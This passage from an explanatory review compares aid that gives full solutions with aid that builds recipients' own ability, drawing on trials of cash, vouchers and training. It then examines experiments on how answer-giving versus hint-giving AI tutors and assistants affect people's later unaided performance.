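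Alvarez, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2018), in *Empowering the poor*, studied people who had relied on aid for years and could hardly afford to refuse it. They interviewed 154 members of the Ngäbe, an indigenous people of Panama, nearly all of them women. Half lived in a region where the government gave very poor households conditional transfers of $100 in cash every two months. The others lived in a region where the conditional transfers were vouchers of the same value for food and household goods. The researchers treated cash as the more autonomy-oriented form because recipients could decide how to spend it. They also compared the 48 people who had recently received training, in farming or crafts for example, with the rest.

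| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | Cash | Vouchers | Training | No training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom in using the aid | 3.95 | 3.04 | 4.08 | 3.21 |
| Empowerment | 3.57 | 3.16 | 3.73 | 3.20 |
| Improvement in living conditions | 4.06 | 3.64 | 4.01 | 3.78 |
| Belief that one's own situation can change | 3.26 | 3.06 | 3.53 | 2.99 |
| Belief that the family's situation can change | 3.43 | 3.20 | 3.85 | 3.07 |

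People who received cash felt freer and more in control of their lives (empowerment), and felt that the programme had helped them more (perceived improvement). Calculated from the averages, the differences were about 0.4 standard deviations for empowerment and 0.5 for perceived improvement. Cash recipients were not significantly more hopeful about the future, but training recipients were. The largest difference was in training recipients' beliefs about their families (about 0.85 standard deviations), including the chance that someone in the household would become independent of government aid. Training recipients did not report significantly better living conditions.

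Training fits the definition of autonomy-oriented help well, so this result seems to favor that kind of help, but people who already felt in control of their lives may have been more likely to sign up. The comparison of cash and vouchers has a different weakness. An official told Alvarez and colleagues that the government had originally chosen at random which communities got cash and which got vouchers, but they studied only one cash region and one voucher region, so any other difference between the two could explain the results. For example, 23% of the people receiving cash could read, compared with 13% of those receiving vouchers.

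Cash is also an imperfect example of autonomy-oriented help. Alvarez and colleagues acknowledge that families this poor must spend most of it on necessities, and Ferolino classified conditional cash transfers as dependency-oriented. The same kind of payment can apparently count as either, depending on whether researchers compare it with vouchers or with unconditional cash.

The programme was meant to last five years but had run for more than ten. Only 3% of those interviewed had a paid job, and Alvarez and colleagues knew of no recipient of either cash or vouchers who had become independent. This suggests that feeling more empowered had not yet freed people from aid. But they interviewed only households still receiving transfers, so their comparison couldn't show whether cash helped more families leave the programme than vouchers did.

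### The same money with a different message

Aid may mark recipients through the way organisations describe it, even when the aid itself is the same. Thomas, Otis and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Toward a science of delivering aid with dignity* by giving 565 residents of two poor settlements in Nairobi 400 Kenyan shillings each. FinDev Gateway's *Beyond “The Poor”* (2024) puts this at about two days' wages. Abraham (2017), in *More Than Money*, registered the plan for analysing the results a few weeks after the experiment had ended, and set out the three messages that recipients might hear:

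- A "Poverty Alleviation Organization" gave financial assistance to the poor to help them meet basic needs such as rent and food (189 people).
- An "Individual Empowerment Organization" gave people resources to pursue their own goals and become self-reliant (174 people).
- A "Community Empowerment Organization" gave people resources to improve their own lives and those of the people they cared about (202 people).

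Recipients then answered questions about their confidence, mood and any stigma they felt. They also chose two short videos to watch from a list of six, two that taught business skills and four that were entertainment. Compared with the poverty message, both empowerment messages made people more confident in their abilities and more hopeful of rising socially. Only the community message significantly reduced stigma and led more people to choose the business videos.

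The money was identical, so the differences must come from the messages. But the result doesn't quite match the distinction between the two kinds of help, because the message about individual self-reliance sounds the most autonomy-oriented, yet it had no significant effect on stigma or on the choice of videos. Perhaps people in these settlements found it more natural, or less selfish, to think of success as something to share. The sample was large enough to detect effects of about 0.3 standard deviations, but the researchers could have missed smaller ones. The empowerment messages also mentioned training, businesses or useful skills, which may have hinted at which videos to choose.

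Stanford News (2020) reports that the researchers also tested the messages on 1,400 potential donors in an online survey, and that the wording made no difference to how much they were willing to give. This finding is relevant to charities that might worry that donors prefer to hear about need.

Money can carry a stigma. Kassirer, Jami and Kouchaki, in *Is In-kind Kinder than Cash?*, connect shame with accepting money, rather than food, from a charity. This complicates the conclusion from Panama that cash is better for recipients' self-respect. A government payment to every very poor family in a region may feel different from a charity's gift. People may also value the freedom of cash while being embarrassed to take it.

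### Does the form of aid affect how well people live?

Trials that measure living standards have found smaller differences between forms of aid than the psychological studies might lead us to expect. In a Kenyan trial described in *The impact of recipient choice on aid effectiveness*, researchers randomly gave low-income people either a development programme or its cost in cash. The programmes provided agricultural training, farm supplies or poultry. The trial could rule out large economic differences between the programmes and cash, since people who received cash consumed at most about $4.25 more per person per month, roughly 10% of average consumption.

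The researchers had also asked each person in advance how much cash they would accept in place of the programme. Whether people got the option they valued more made no discernible difference to their consumption, well-being or feelings of autonomy. That is surprising if the freedom to choose explains why people in Panama felt better with cash.

Another trial, *Alleviating time poverty among the working poor*, followed 1,070 working mothers in a Nairobi settlement for six weeks. Some received three weeks of time-saving services, some received cash, and a control group received neither. The services resembled dependency-oriented help because someone else took over a chore. Well-being, stress and relationship conflict improved by similar amounts in all three groups, so neither form of aid had a detectable advantage over the other or over no aid.

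The longest follow-up is of a programme in Uganda, which Alvarez and colleagues describe, citing a 2013 paper by Blattman, Fiala and Martinez. Groups applied for grants to pay for training or start businesses, and received about $382 per person with no supervision. Four years later they had more business assets and higher earnings than a control group. This is good evidence that autonomy-oriented help can have lasting benefits, but it doesn't show whether dependency-oriented help would have held the same people back, because no comparison group received full solutions.

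### How could researchers test for lasting effects?

Sierksma and Shutts describe a cycle through which help might preserve inequality. People think a group is less able, so they give it more help, which makes the group look even less able. If that help consists of answers, the group's members also get less practice and may eventually actually become less able. Researchers have evidence for several individual steps, but none of the studies above followed a group through the whole cycle. A child's judgement of a cartoon, or a rating made a few minutes after getting an answer, can't show that help makes a hierarchy between real groups last longer.

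A better test could use the struggling school and its wealthy neighbour. Researchers would randomly assign pupils at the struggling school to one of three groups. For a year, older pupils from the wealthy school would tutor the first group by giving answers and the second, for the same number of hours, by giving hints. The third group would get no tutoring. Other pupils would get the same two kinds of help from a school of equal rank, to show whether the tutors' status mattered. Half of each tutored group would get help in private and half in front of classmates.

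The main outcome would be how well pupils solved new problems on their own once the tutors had gone. Researchers would measure this at the end of the year and again one and two years later. They would also need to test the wealthy school's pupils, because a hierarchy depends on the gap between groups. Tutors can learn from explaining things, so tutoring with hints might improve results at both schools and leave the gap as wide as before.

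To measure marking, the researchers would ask teachers and classmates to rate each pupil's ability, then compare the ratings with the pupil's results. They would also record whether teachers recommended the pupil for advanced classes, since a bad reputation does the most harm when it makes someone miss an opportunity.

The study would need about 390 pupils in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, compared with the ten students per condition in Nadler's videotape experiments and the 77 people per region in Panama. It would need many more pupils if researchers assigned whole schools instead of individuals. Researchers should also plan to stop early if the pupils who got answers fell badly behind.

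Dependency-oriented help would have entrenched the hierarchy if those pupils did worse on their own two years later and the gap with the wealthy school was wider than for pupils who got hints. If they did just as well but their teachers still underrated them, the help would have affected only how they were seen.

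## Is autonomy-oriented help always better for the recipient?

Autonomy-oriented help isn't always better for the recipient. People often gain more from a full solution when they need immediate relief, when the problem is unlikely to recur, or when their obstacle is something other than a lack of skill. Comparing the two kinds of help is also difficult because researchers disagree about whether some common forms of aid are autonomy-oriented or dependency-oriented.

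### Is money a tool or a full solution?

In their surveys, Knab and colleagues counted government money for refugees as autonomy-oriented help, and food coupons and clothes as dependency-oriented help. Hanioti, Roblain and colleagues (2024), in *A Helpful Measure to Measure Help*, grouped money with clothes. They reason that both protect a person for a while, but that the person needs the helpers again once the money runs out and the clothes wear out.

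Hanioti and colleagues were developing a questionnaire about helping refugees, with one scale for "giving" and one for "acting". Giving means relieving suffering by meeting basic needs, and includes donating money, food, clothes or toys. Acting means addressing injustice, for example by joining a demonstration or signing a petition. They expected scores on the giving scale to correlate with a general liking for dependency-oriented help, and scores on the acting scale with a liking for autonomy-oriented help.

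Among 370 mostly French adults, giving correlated .38 with the first attitude and .33 with the second, and acting correlated .29 with the first and .38 with the second. Both differences are in the expected direction, but calculations from the published correlations suggest that neither is statistically significant. None of the 13 items involves teaching refugees anything, so the acting scale measures political support more than autonomy-oriented help as Nadler defined it.

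Knab and colleagues also acknowledge that they had trouble measuring the two kinds of help separately. This is difficult partly because the same transfer can be either kind, depending on who controls its use and what it lets the recipient do next.

Restricting how recipients spend aid can reduce its value to them. The World Food Programme gave each refugee in Kenya's Kalobeyei settlement $14 a month, which they could spend only on food. In June 2019 it dropped this restriction for 1,050 households in one part of the settlement and kept it for the other 7,000. Siu, Sterck and Rodgers (2021), in *The Freedom to Choose*, found that many restricted households resold food for cash, typically at 18% to 38% below shop prices. To buy $1 of soap, such a household had to sell food worth $1.22 to $1.61 in the shops.

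Households that could spend the money freely reported higher well-being. Households whose spending was restricted spent less on alcohol, tobacco and restaurants, but were not significantly better nourished. Dropping the restriction gave recipients more control, but it can't have made many of them self-sufficient, because the $14 was meant to cover about 2,100 calories a day and left little to invest.

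A larger sum of money can give recipients the means to help themselves. McIntosh and Zeitlin (2020), in *Using Household Grants to Benchmark the Cost Effectiveness of a USAID Workforce Readiness Program*, studied 1,848 poor, underemployed young people in Rwanda who had signed up for job and business training. Public lotteries determined whether they got the training, unconditional cash, both or neither. The training cost $332 per person offered it. A cash programme costing the same would have given each recipient about $255, more than these young people earned in an average year.

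Eighteen months after the study began, the cash had improved income, consumption, productive assets and well-being more than the training had. The training did better only on business knowledge. Cash recipients were more likely to move from wage work into self-employment, so the money apparently served as capital. Neither programme raised the overall employment rate. The training had ended only eight or nine months before these measurements, and skills may take longer than money to produce benefits.

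Adding training to cash doesn't necessarily help either. In Rwanda, the two together achieved no more than the sum of their separate effects, and sometimes less. *Strengthening women's empowerment and gender equality in fragile contexts*, a systematic review, reports that cash transfers increased women's involvement in businesses, and that programmes with extra components such as training didn't have larger effects. But cash doesn't bring every kind of autonomy, since the review found that it had no effect on women's part in decision making.

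### When is a full solution better?

In an emergency, people can't wait until they have learned to help themselves. A family with nothing to eat tonight needs food before training. Hanioti and colleagues likewise suggest that giving may have to come first in an immediate crisis. The helper can teach later, when the recipient has the time and attention to learn.

People also have good reason to leave some tasks to others permanently. Most people never learn to set broken bones or repair lifts, and nobody thinks less of them for it. *From Autonomy to Sovereignty* (Jang, Carrington and Begel, 2026), a review of 90 papers on technology for disabled people, cites research in which wheelchair users who could do a task themselves with a device preferred to have a carer do it when using the device took more effort than it was worth.

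Skill is also little use against some barriers. The proverb about teaching a man to fish assumes that there are fish to catch and that he is allowed to catch them. If 100 people compete for 20 jobs, training all of them leaves 80 without work unless the training creates jobs. A refugee who is a trained nurse but has no right to work doesn't need more training. In South Africa, where unemployment is very high, more than 30% of the population receive government payments. The anthropologist James Ferguson argues in *Give a Man a Fish* that such payments have reduced poverty there.

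In *Social welfare schemes*, a review of the book, Burkot (2015) describes an almost instinctive resistance among development organisations to giving money away, because they fear it will make people dependent. But if no jobs are available, people without payments usually have to depend on someone else, such as a relative with a wage. Payments may give them more freedom than relying on that person would.

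### When does learning save time?

For problems that skill can solve, whether autonomy-oriented help is better depends largely on how often the problem recurs. Suppose a woman has to renew her residence permit. She can take the form to an advice centre, where a volunteer fills it in, but the journey and the wait take three hours. Or she can take a ten-hour course and then complete each form at home in one hour.

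| Forms she will need | Her hours if a volunteer does them | Her hours if she takes the course | Hours saved by learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 11 | −8 |
| 2 | 6 | 12 | −6 |
| 5 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 10 | 30 | 20 | 10 |

If she will become a citizen after two renewals, the course takes six hours more than it saves her. She breaks even after five forms, which is the learning time divided by the time she saves on each form: 10 ÷ (3 − 1) = 5. If completing a form herself took three hours or more, learning would not save her time however many forms she needed.

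The course may also fail for some people. If only half of those who take it learn to fill in the form, and the rest go back to the volunteer, the average saving falls to one hour per form and the break-even point rises to ten.

The comparison also changes if we count the volunteer's time. Suppose the volunteer takes an hour to fill in each form and ten hours to teach a course to ten people, or one hour per person. For someone who needs four forms, the course saves the volunteer three hours but takes two more hours of the learner's time. An advice centre could therefore encourage people to become independent mainly because it is short of staff. That might be sensible, since the centre could then help more people, but this learner would be better off if someone filled in her forms.

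Hours aren't the only thing that matters. What she learns may help with other forms, and it protects her if the centre closes, but a mistake on a residence permit could harm her far more than a morning in a queue. The calculation also assumes that she wants the finished form. It would make no sense for the pupil with the train question, because nobody needs the answer and her teacher set the question so that she would learn the method.

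### The case against teaching people to fish

An offer to teach can have bad side effects even when learning would benefit the recipient. The offer fits the compensatory model of Brickman and colleagues, in which people are responsible for solving a problem but not for causing it. But onlookers who hear that people can solve their own problem may conclude that those people also caused it, as in the moral model.

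In *Lean in messages increase attributions of women's responsibility for gender inequality*, Kim, Fitzsimons and Kay (2018) studied messages like those in *Lean In*, a book that urges women to overcome inner barriers such as a lack of confidence. People who encountered the messages thought women were more able to solve gender inequality at work, but also more responsible for both creating and solving it. In one study, such messages also made people prefer measures that change women over measures that change the system. The effects were weaker when the messages explained that outside obstacles had produced the inner barriers.

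Desgrosseilliers and Stinson (2023), in *Burdened and Blamed*, tested the idea again in two experiments with 812 people, using a Canadian Armed Forces video about individual women who had succeeded in the military. Participants first read that only 16% of military personnel were women. Those who then watched the video put more of the burden of solving this inequality on women. The video increased blame only indirectly, through this added burden: people who placed a heavier burden on women also tended to blame them more. This is weaker evidence than the earlier research provided that holding people responsible for solving a problem leads to blaming them for causing it.

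A video isn't help, and someone who gains a useful skill may have less to fear from what onlookers think. The Institute for Gender and the Economy's *How women's empowerment messaging may impede gender equality* suggests that people may make the same mistake about immigrants or people on low incomes. This is plausible, but the studies it discusses were about women.

Self-help messages may also discourage people from acting together, as the University of Exeter's *"Lean In" messages can lower women's motivation to protest gender inequality* suggests. If help encourages a few people to rise on their own and the rest to stop protesting, the gap between the groups could stay as wide as before, contrary to the status-relations model's prediction.

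Teaching can also delay relief. Helpers who apply the compensatory model to someone who needs treatment may withhold what would help now and offer something that might help later. In Rwanda, young people offered training had more savings and business assets after 18 months than those offered nothing, but their income and consumption were no higher. Someone who was short of food at the start would have had reason to prefer cash, even if the training later proved useful.

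A helper may also have fixed ideas about what recipients should become. This comes close to the enlightenment model, in which people supposedly need discipline because they can't be trusted to find the solution themselves. In the Nairobi experiment described above, the message about community worked better than the one about individual self-reliance. One of the researchers, Hazel Markus, told Stanford News that many aid organisations come from rich countries that value individual achievement, and that they build this value into their work even where it fits badly. Such an organisation might see a woman who shares her earnings with relatives as a failed entrepreneur, although she may be doing what she set out to do.

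Asking recipients is one way to avoid this. Thomas and colleagues had small groups of recipients predict which message would best motivate people in their community to build skills. Their predictions ranked the messages more accurately than small pilot experiments did.

Full solutions also carry risks. Food vouchers can impose a helper's ideas as firmly as a training course can. *Implications of Cash Transfer Programs for Mental Health Promotion among Families* notes that even cash can leave families feeling stigmatised or less independent.

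### Choosing to depend on someone

Sometimes people want to rely on someone else even though they could learn to manage. Asking a friend to cook dinner or letting a partner drive can be part of being close. In *Love me, because I rely on you*, Teng, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran nine studies with 2,535 participants to test whether people show romantic interest by asking for dependency-oriented help, meaning full solutions. People who were thinking about romance were more inclined to ask for this kind of help. The tasks included planning a trip and buying a bottle of wine, according to *Asking for help as a flirting strategy* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025).

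The requests also seemed to work. *Initial Test for Study 6*, part of the supplement to the paper, describes an experiment in which 428 single Americans had the answers and hints to a set of questions. The researchers first prompted some participants to think about romance. A partner then asked each participant for either five answers or five hints.

| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Partner asked for answers | Partner asked for hints |
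|---|---|---|
| Attraction to the partner, after thinking about romance | 5.74 | 4.81 |
| Attraction to the partner, control group | 5.02 | 4.82 |

Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant. Across both groups, people felt more powerful when the partner asked for answers (5.55 compared with 5.05). This fits the view that giving full solutions puts the helper in a higher position. But the person asking may have been glad to accept the lower position in return for closeness.

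The researchers had not planned how many people to recruit and collected the data in two rounds, which makes a chance result more likely, although the published studies found effects in the same direction. Dependence between men and women also isn't always harmless. In the research by Bareket and colleagues, people who believed that men should look after women were especially likely to give or seek dependency-oriented help. Members of a lower-status group also often lack the freedom to walk away that two people flirting usually have.

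### Is control more important than independence?

These cases suggest that help is better judged by whether recipients control its terms than by whether they end up independent. Jang and colleagues argue for this standard in technology for disabled people, where designers have long aimed to let users complete tasks without relying on anyone. They point out that even a power wheelchair user's "independent" journey relies on paved roads, electricity and repairs.

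"Relational sovereignty" is a proposed term for a disabled person's recognised authority to decide when to act alone, when to rely on others and on what terms. On this account, dependence means living on terms that someone else has imposed, whether a person is alone with a device or has people helping. A man who chooses his carer and tells her what to do is therefore not dependent, although she does a great deal for him. He would become dependent if his local authority replaced her with a machine he didn't want, even if he then did everything himself.

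This standard explains several of the cases above better than the distinction between tools and solutions does. The refugees in Kalobeyei preferred being able to decide how to spend the same $14. IDinsight's *Lessons from an unconditional cash transfer program in a refugee community* reports that many refugees in Uganda also valued being able to spend cash on whatever they needed.

*The impact of recipient choice on aid effectiveness* found that Kenyans felt no more autonomous when they received the aid they valued more. They were given that aid by chance and did not choose it, so the result is only weak evidence against the benefits of control.

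A more serious objection is that people usually need some ability or means of their own to control the terms of help. In Kalobeyei, 89% of households were in debt, and some had given a shopkeeper their bank or SIM cards as security. Siu and colleagues found that lifting the restriction on spending did much less for households that depended on their food retailer in this way. They were allowed to buy what they liked, but the shopkeeper still held their card. Jang and colleagues likewise describe people with intellectual disabilities who gain a sense of belonging from working with personal assistants but are vulnerable to the assistants' schedules and attitudes.

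Recipients may need a different ability from the one the helper has. Someone who hires a plumber doesn't have to know how to fix a boiler, but it helps to have money, to be able to find another plumber and to know enough to notice a bad job. A legal right to help can also give recipients some control, as can a relative or advocate who speaks for someone unable to bargain alone. Without anything like these, recipients keep control only while the helper is willing to let them.

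If the struggling school hired tutors from its wealthy neighbour, set the timetable and could replace them at the end of term, its pupils might take an answer from a tutor without feeling that they had accepted a lower rank. But the school would need its own budget and teachers who could tell whether the pupils were learning.

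## How do people respond to full answers and hints from AI?

People readily take full answers from AI, and in several experiments people who had AI help later did worse on their own than people who had none. Other experiments found no loss, and some found a gain. AI help can also make people doubt their competence, particularly when they haven't asked for it. No study appears to have tested the status-relations model with an AI as the helper.

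Whether help feels threatening is a separate question from how it affects learning. The pupil with the train question might accept the answer "sixty" from a chatbot without embarrassment and still be stuck on the bus question. An experienced consultant might feel insulted when a chatbot offers to help, yet lose no skill.

### Does help from AI threaten people?

In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, Harari and Amir (2025) asked American full-time workers to imagine preparing a presentation for a client. In the first experiment, 761 people read about help from either ChatGPT or a colleague called Taylor. Some read that they had asked for help, while others read that a message had popped up telling them to upload the data so the helper could work on some ideas.

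In the second experiment, with 571 people, the helper was always an AI add-on for PowerPoint. It either responded to a request, offered help and waited for permission, or produced a draft presentation without asking. In both experiments, participants rated how willing they were to accept the help and how threatened they felt, the latter using statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence".

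| Helper | How the help began | Threat | Willingness to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague | Requested | 1.83 | 6.24 |
| ChatGPT | Requested | 2.37 | 5.43 |
| Colleague | Unrequested | 2.83 | 5.46 |
| ChatGPT | Unrequested | 2.70 | 4.91 |
| PowerPoint add-on | Requested | 2.47 | 5.38 |
| PowerPoint add-on | Offered, awaiting permission | 2.93 | 4.88 |
| PowerPoint add-on | Draft made without asking | 2.84 | 5.08 |

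Unrequested help was more threatening than requested help from every helper. The difference was a full point for the colleague but only a third of a point for ChatGPT, because requested help was more threatening from ChatGPT than from a colleague, while unrequested help was about equally threatening from both. Harari and Amir suggest that asking a colleague is part of an exchange of favours, which makes the help easier to accept, and that people have no such relationship with ChatGPT, but they did not measure this.

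Judging by the published figures, threat accounts for only about a quarter of the drop in participants' willingness to accept help when ChatGPT offered it unasked. Participants were also less willing to accept unrequested help from ChatGPT than from the colleague, although they found ChatGPT no more threatening. Perhaps they didn't want to upload a client's data to it.

Whether the AI asked for permission made no significant difference to how threatened people felt. The closest thing to a full answer in either experiment was a finished draft, which people found no more threatening than an offer to work on some ideas. But these two conditions also differed in whether the AI waited for permission, and neither experiment included hints, so we can't tell whether people find full answers from AI more threatening than hints.

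In these experiments, as in the research on assumptive help between groups, the helper rather than the recipient decides that help is needed. But the Arab pupils who got answers from a Jewish experimenter belonged to a group with a recognised rank and a history with the helper's group. Harari and Amir did not measure group status or ask whether participants ranked AI above or below people, or saw it as an outgroup at all. Their questions about threat concerned personal competence. Participants also imagined the help rather than receiving it.

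Differences in personal rank may affect how people respond to help. Harari and Amir cite earlier research in which unrequested help was more threatening when it came from a higher-status person. They also cite a study by Diebel and colleagues in which proactive AI made people feel less competent, particularly when the AI showed a lot of knowledge. To test the status-relations model itself, researchers would have to make people think of humans and AI as groups, vary whether the ranking between them seemed likely to last, and let people choose between answers, hints and no help.

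Many people, such as those who use a chatbot like a calculator, probably don't compare humans and AI as two groups. A translator whose profession is losing work to AI might, so the status-relations model would apply more naturally to the translator.

### Pupils with an answer-giving or a hint-giving tutor

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly 1,000 high school pupils one of two tutors based on GPT-4, or no AI, while the pupils practised maths. One tutor worked like ordinary ChatGPT and would give answers, while the other gave hints and drew on material from teachers. The pupils were in Turkey, and the control group had only their textbook and notes (Knowledge at Wharton, *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*).

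During practice, pupils with the answer-giving tutor scored 48% higher than the control group, and those with the hint-giving tutor scored 127% higher. On a later exam without AI, pupils who had used the answer-giving tutor scored 17% lower than the control group, and those who had used the hint-giving tutor scored about the same as the control group.

Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* and found the exam results less certain than they first appeared. The original researchers had assigned whole classrooms to each kind of help, and only 13 of the 44 classrooms in the analysis had the answer-giving tutor. After correction for the small number of classrooms, the p value for the exam loss rose from .02 to about .11. The difference between the two tutors on the exam was not significant either (p about .14), but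 the practice gains remained clear.

Pupils' gains in practice with the hint-giving tutor also did not clearly carry over to the exam. They scored more than twice as high as the control group in practice, but Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues estimate that their exam result was likely between 4 percentage points below the control group's and 3 above. The exam came only minutes after practice and had similar problems, so pupils had a good opportunity to show what they had just learned. Teachers' contributions may also explain some of the difference between the tutors, since the hint-giving one could have been more accurate as well as less likely to give answers.

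### What happens when the AI disappears?

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, starting with ones like 5/6 − 1/3. Some could use OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given it every solution, so participants could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone.

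Participants earned the same amount however well they did and could skip any problem, so Liu and colleagues treated skipping as a sign that someone had stopped trying. People who had used the AI solved fewer of the last three problems and skipped more than the control group.

This comparison had a serious flaw. To remove people who couldn't do basic fractions, Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI could pass by copying its answers. After this and an attention check, 97% of the people with AI remained in the analysis, compared with 74% of those without it. The control group had probably lost many of its weakest members, which would make the AI look harmful even if it had no effect.

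The second experiment, with 667 people, fixed this by starting with three easy problems that everyone did without help. The researchers excluded people who solved none of these, which removed similar proportions of both groups (11.7% with AI and 12.9% without). They also gave the control group a sidebar showing the solutions to the easy problems and removed it before the test, so both groups lost something from the screen.

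In the third experiment, 201 people answered reading comprehension questions from practice material for the SAT, an American university entrance test. The AI group had help with five questions and then did three alone. The control group again had a sidebar that disappeared, this time containing general test-taking advice.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, AI group | Solved, control | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control |
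|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | 305 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 2: fractions, flaw fixed | 585 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 3: reading | 168 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The figures are the average share of the three unaided problems that people solved or skipped. All the differences are significant except skipping in the second experiment. The second experiment fixed the flaw, and the loss on fractions fell from 0.17 to 0.06. A loss of 0.06 is about one extra unsolved problem for every five or six people. The second experiment was also much larger, so it is the better guide to the size of the effect.

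The control group had just practised 11 fraction problems and people who copied answers had not, so doing worse than the control group doesn't mean that the AI damaged an ability they already had. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who get answers in seconds also come to find ordinary effort slow and never discover what they can do alone, but they measured neither process. Some people may have been annoyed to lose a tool that had solved the problems for them, and there was no penalty for skipping. The test followed immediately, so the effect could have faded within the hour.

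### Did answers do the damage?

At the end of the second experiment, people in the AI group reported how they had used the AI. Most (61%) had mainly taken answers, 27% had asked for hints or clarification, and 12% had not used it. Only the people who took answers did worse on the test than the control group.

| How people used the AI | People | Solved | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 189 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
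| For hints or clarification | 82 | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| Not at all | 37 | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| Control group, no AI available | 277 | 0.77 | 0.07 |

This evidence for hints is weaker than it looks because people chose how to use the AI, and those who chose answers may have differed from the rest before they started. Someone who wanted to finish quickly would be likely both to copy answers and to skip the test problems. Liu and colleagues found no significant differences between the groups on the three easy problems at the start, but those are a weak test of how people cope with hard ones.

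People who ignored the AI solved 89% of the test problems, compared with 77% in the control group, although neither group had used any AI. Having a sidebar they didn't use is unlikely to have taught them fractions, so they were probably better at the task or more determined. The gap is as large as the one between people who took hints and people who took answers, which shows how much differences in skill or determination can matter.

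Most of the people using GPT-5 took answers freely, unlike the pupils in Nadler and Halabi's experiment who refused all answers from a better school. The GPT-5 users had no rival group to think about and nobody watching them, which fits the view that people resist full solutions because of who provides them.

### Learning to code with AI

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied 52 software developers who regularly used the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

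The developers with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations, and did not finish the tasks significantly faster. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, gives the averages as 50% with AI and 67% without, a slightly bigger gap than 4.15 points implies. The largest difference was on questions about finding errors in code. Developers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, so they had more practice.

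Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of how people used the assistant. Four developers who only had it write code averaged 39% on the quiz. Two others had it write their code, then asked it questions until they understood the result, and averaged 86%. A full solution can evidently teach someone who studies it. However, two people are far too few for a reliable comparison with four, and these developers had chosen how to work, like the people in the fractions experiment.

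In the pilot studies for this experiment, some participants used AI when they weren't supposed to, which is a problem for online research in general. On one recruitment platform, 35% of the control group did so in the first pilot, and about a quarter did in the next, despite more explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin then changed platform and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues asked participants not to use outside help, and their results would be less accurate if some participants used it anyway.

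### Why do some trials find no loss?

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that students learned more with AI. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Some could use ChatGPT and other AI tools, while the rest could use only traditional resources.

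Students who had been free to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the control group's 56.3% on a test taken without AI straight afterwards. They were still 3.9 points ahead a week later, and they also wrote better essays without AI. The gains on the two tests were modest, at 0.28 and 0.21 standard deviations, but this is one of the few trials to check whether any effect lasted beyond the session.

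Students in this trial most often asked ChatGPT to explain concepts. Contractor and Reyes classified 61% of those who used AI as working with it and 9% as having it do the work for them. Most of the rest did both. The few who handed over the work submitted better essays on the day but had no such advantage a week later. Again, the researchers had not assigned them to use AI this way.

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, tested 1,174 adults in Argentina on a more practical task. Participants read an email from an imaginary boss, worked out what was wrong in a business and replied with a proposed solution. Those with an AI assistant did much better. When they later answered questions without it, they did no worse than people who had never had it, and those with less education did slightly better (by 0.17 standard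 deviations).

This result is reassuring about understanding but is weaker evidence about skill. The later questions were about the same business problem, so people could do well by remembering what they and the AI had worked out.

In the Argentine trial, people with more education outscored those with less by 0.55 standard deviations without AI and by 0.14 with it. Among people who had used AI, the gap was 0.20 on the later questions. Help that completes much of a task can therefore bring two groups' results close together while it lasts, even if their abilities remain further apart. Cruces and colleagues did not study how the groups saw each other's status.

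The trials' results may differ partly because participants were paid differently. The people who did fractions and the developers who learned Trio received a fixed sum, and the developers were also told to work as fast as possible. The American undergraduates and the Argentine adults could earn more by doing well, including on the questions they answered alone, which gave them a reason to learn from the AI.

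The tasks also differed. Someone who copies the answer to a fraction problem misses the practice the problem was meant to provide, but a student who asks for an explanation of gene editing may learn exactly what the test requires. The undergraduates with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching for information, so the AI seems to have freed some of them to study.

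Other trials have had mixed results. Contractor and Reyes cite one in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not that of junior ones. Perhaps the senior lawyers knew enough to learn from a good draft, just as a hint helps most when a pupil can connect it to something they already know. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review, found effects on unaided ability that ranged from clearly negative to clearly positive. It describes the idea that learning depends on how people divide the work with the AI as plausible but unproven, because none of the studies it covered had randomised that division.

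### What could people lose over months or years?

Most of these trials lasted an hour or less, and the longer studies did not randomise who used AI. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analysed millions of interactions on a commercial maths platform from the almost three years after ChatGPT appeared. It concluded that AI had reduced both the time students spent on problems and what they learned from them. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site. Those whose practice records looked more like AI use tended to improve more slowly, except among users linked to two elite contests.

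Doctors may lose practice as well. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) discusses a study of colonoscopy at several centres. Doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations before the centres introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. The study had no comparison group, so changes in the patients or in the doctors' workload could have contributed to the drop.

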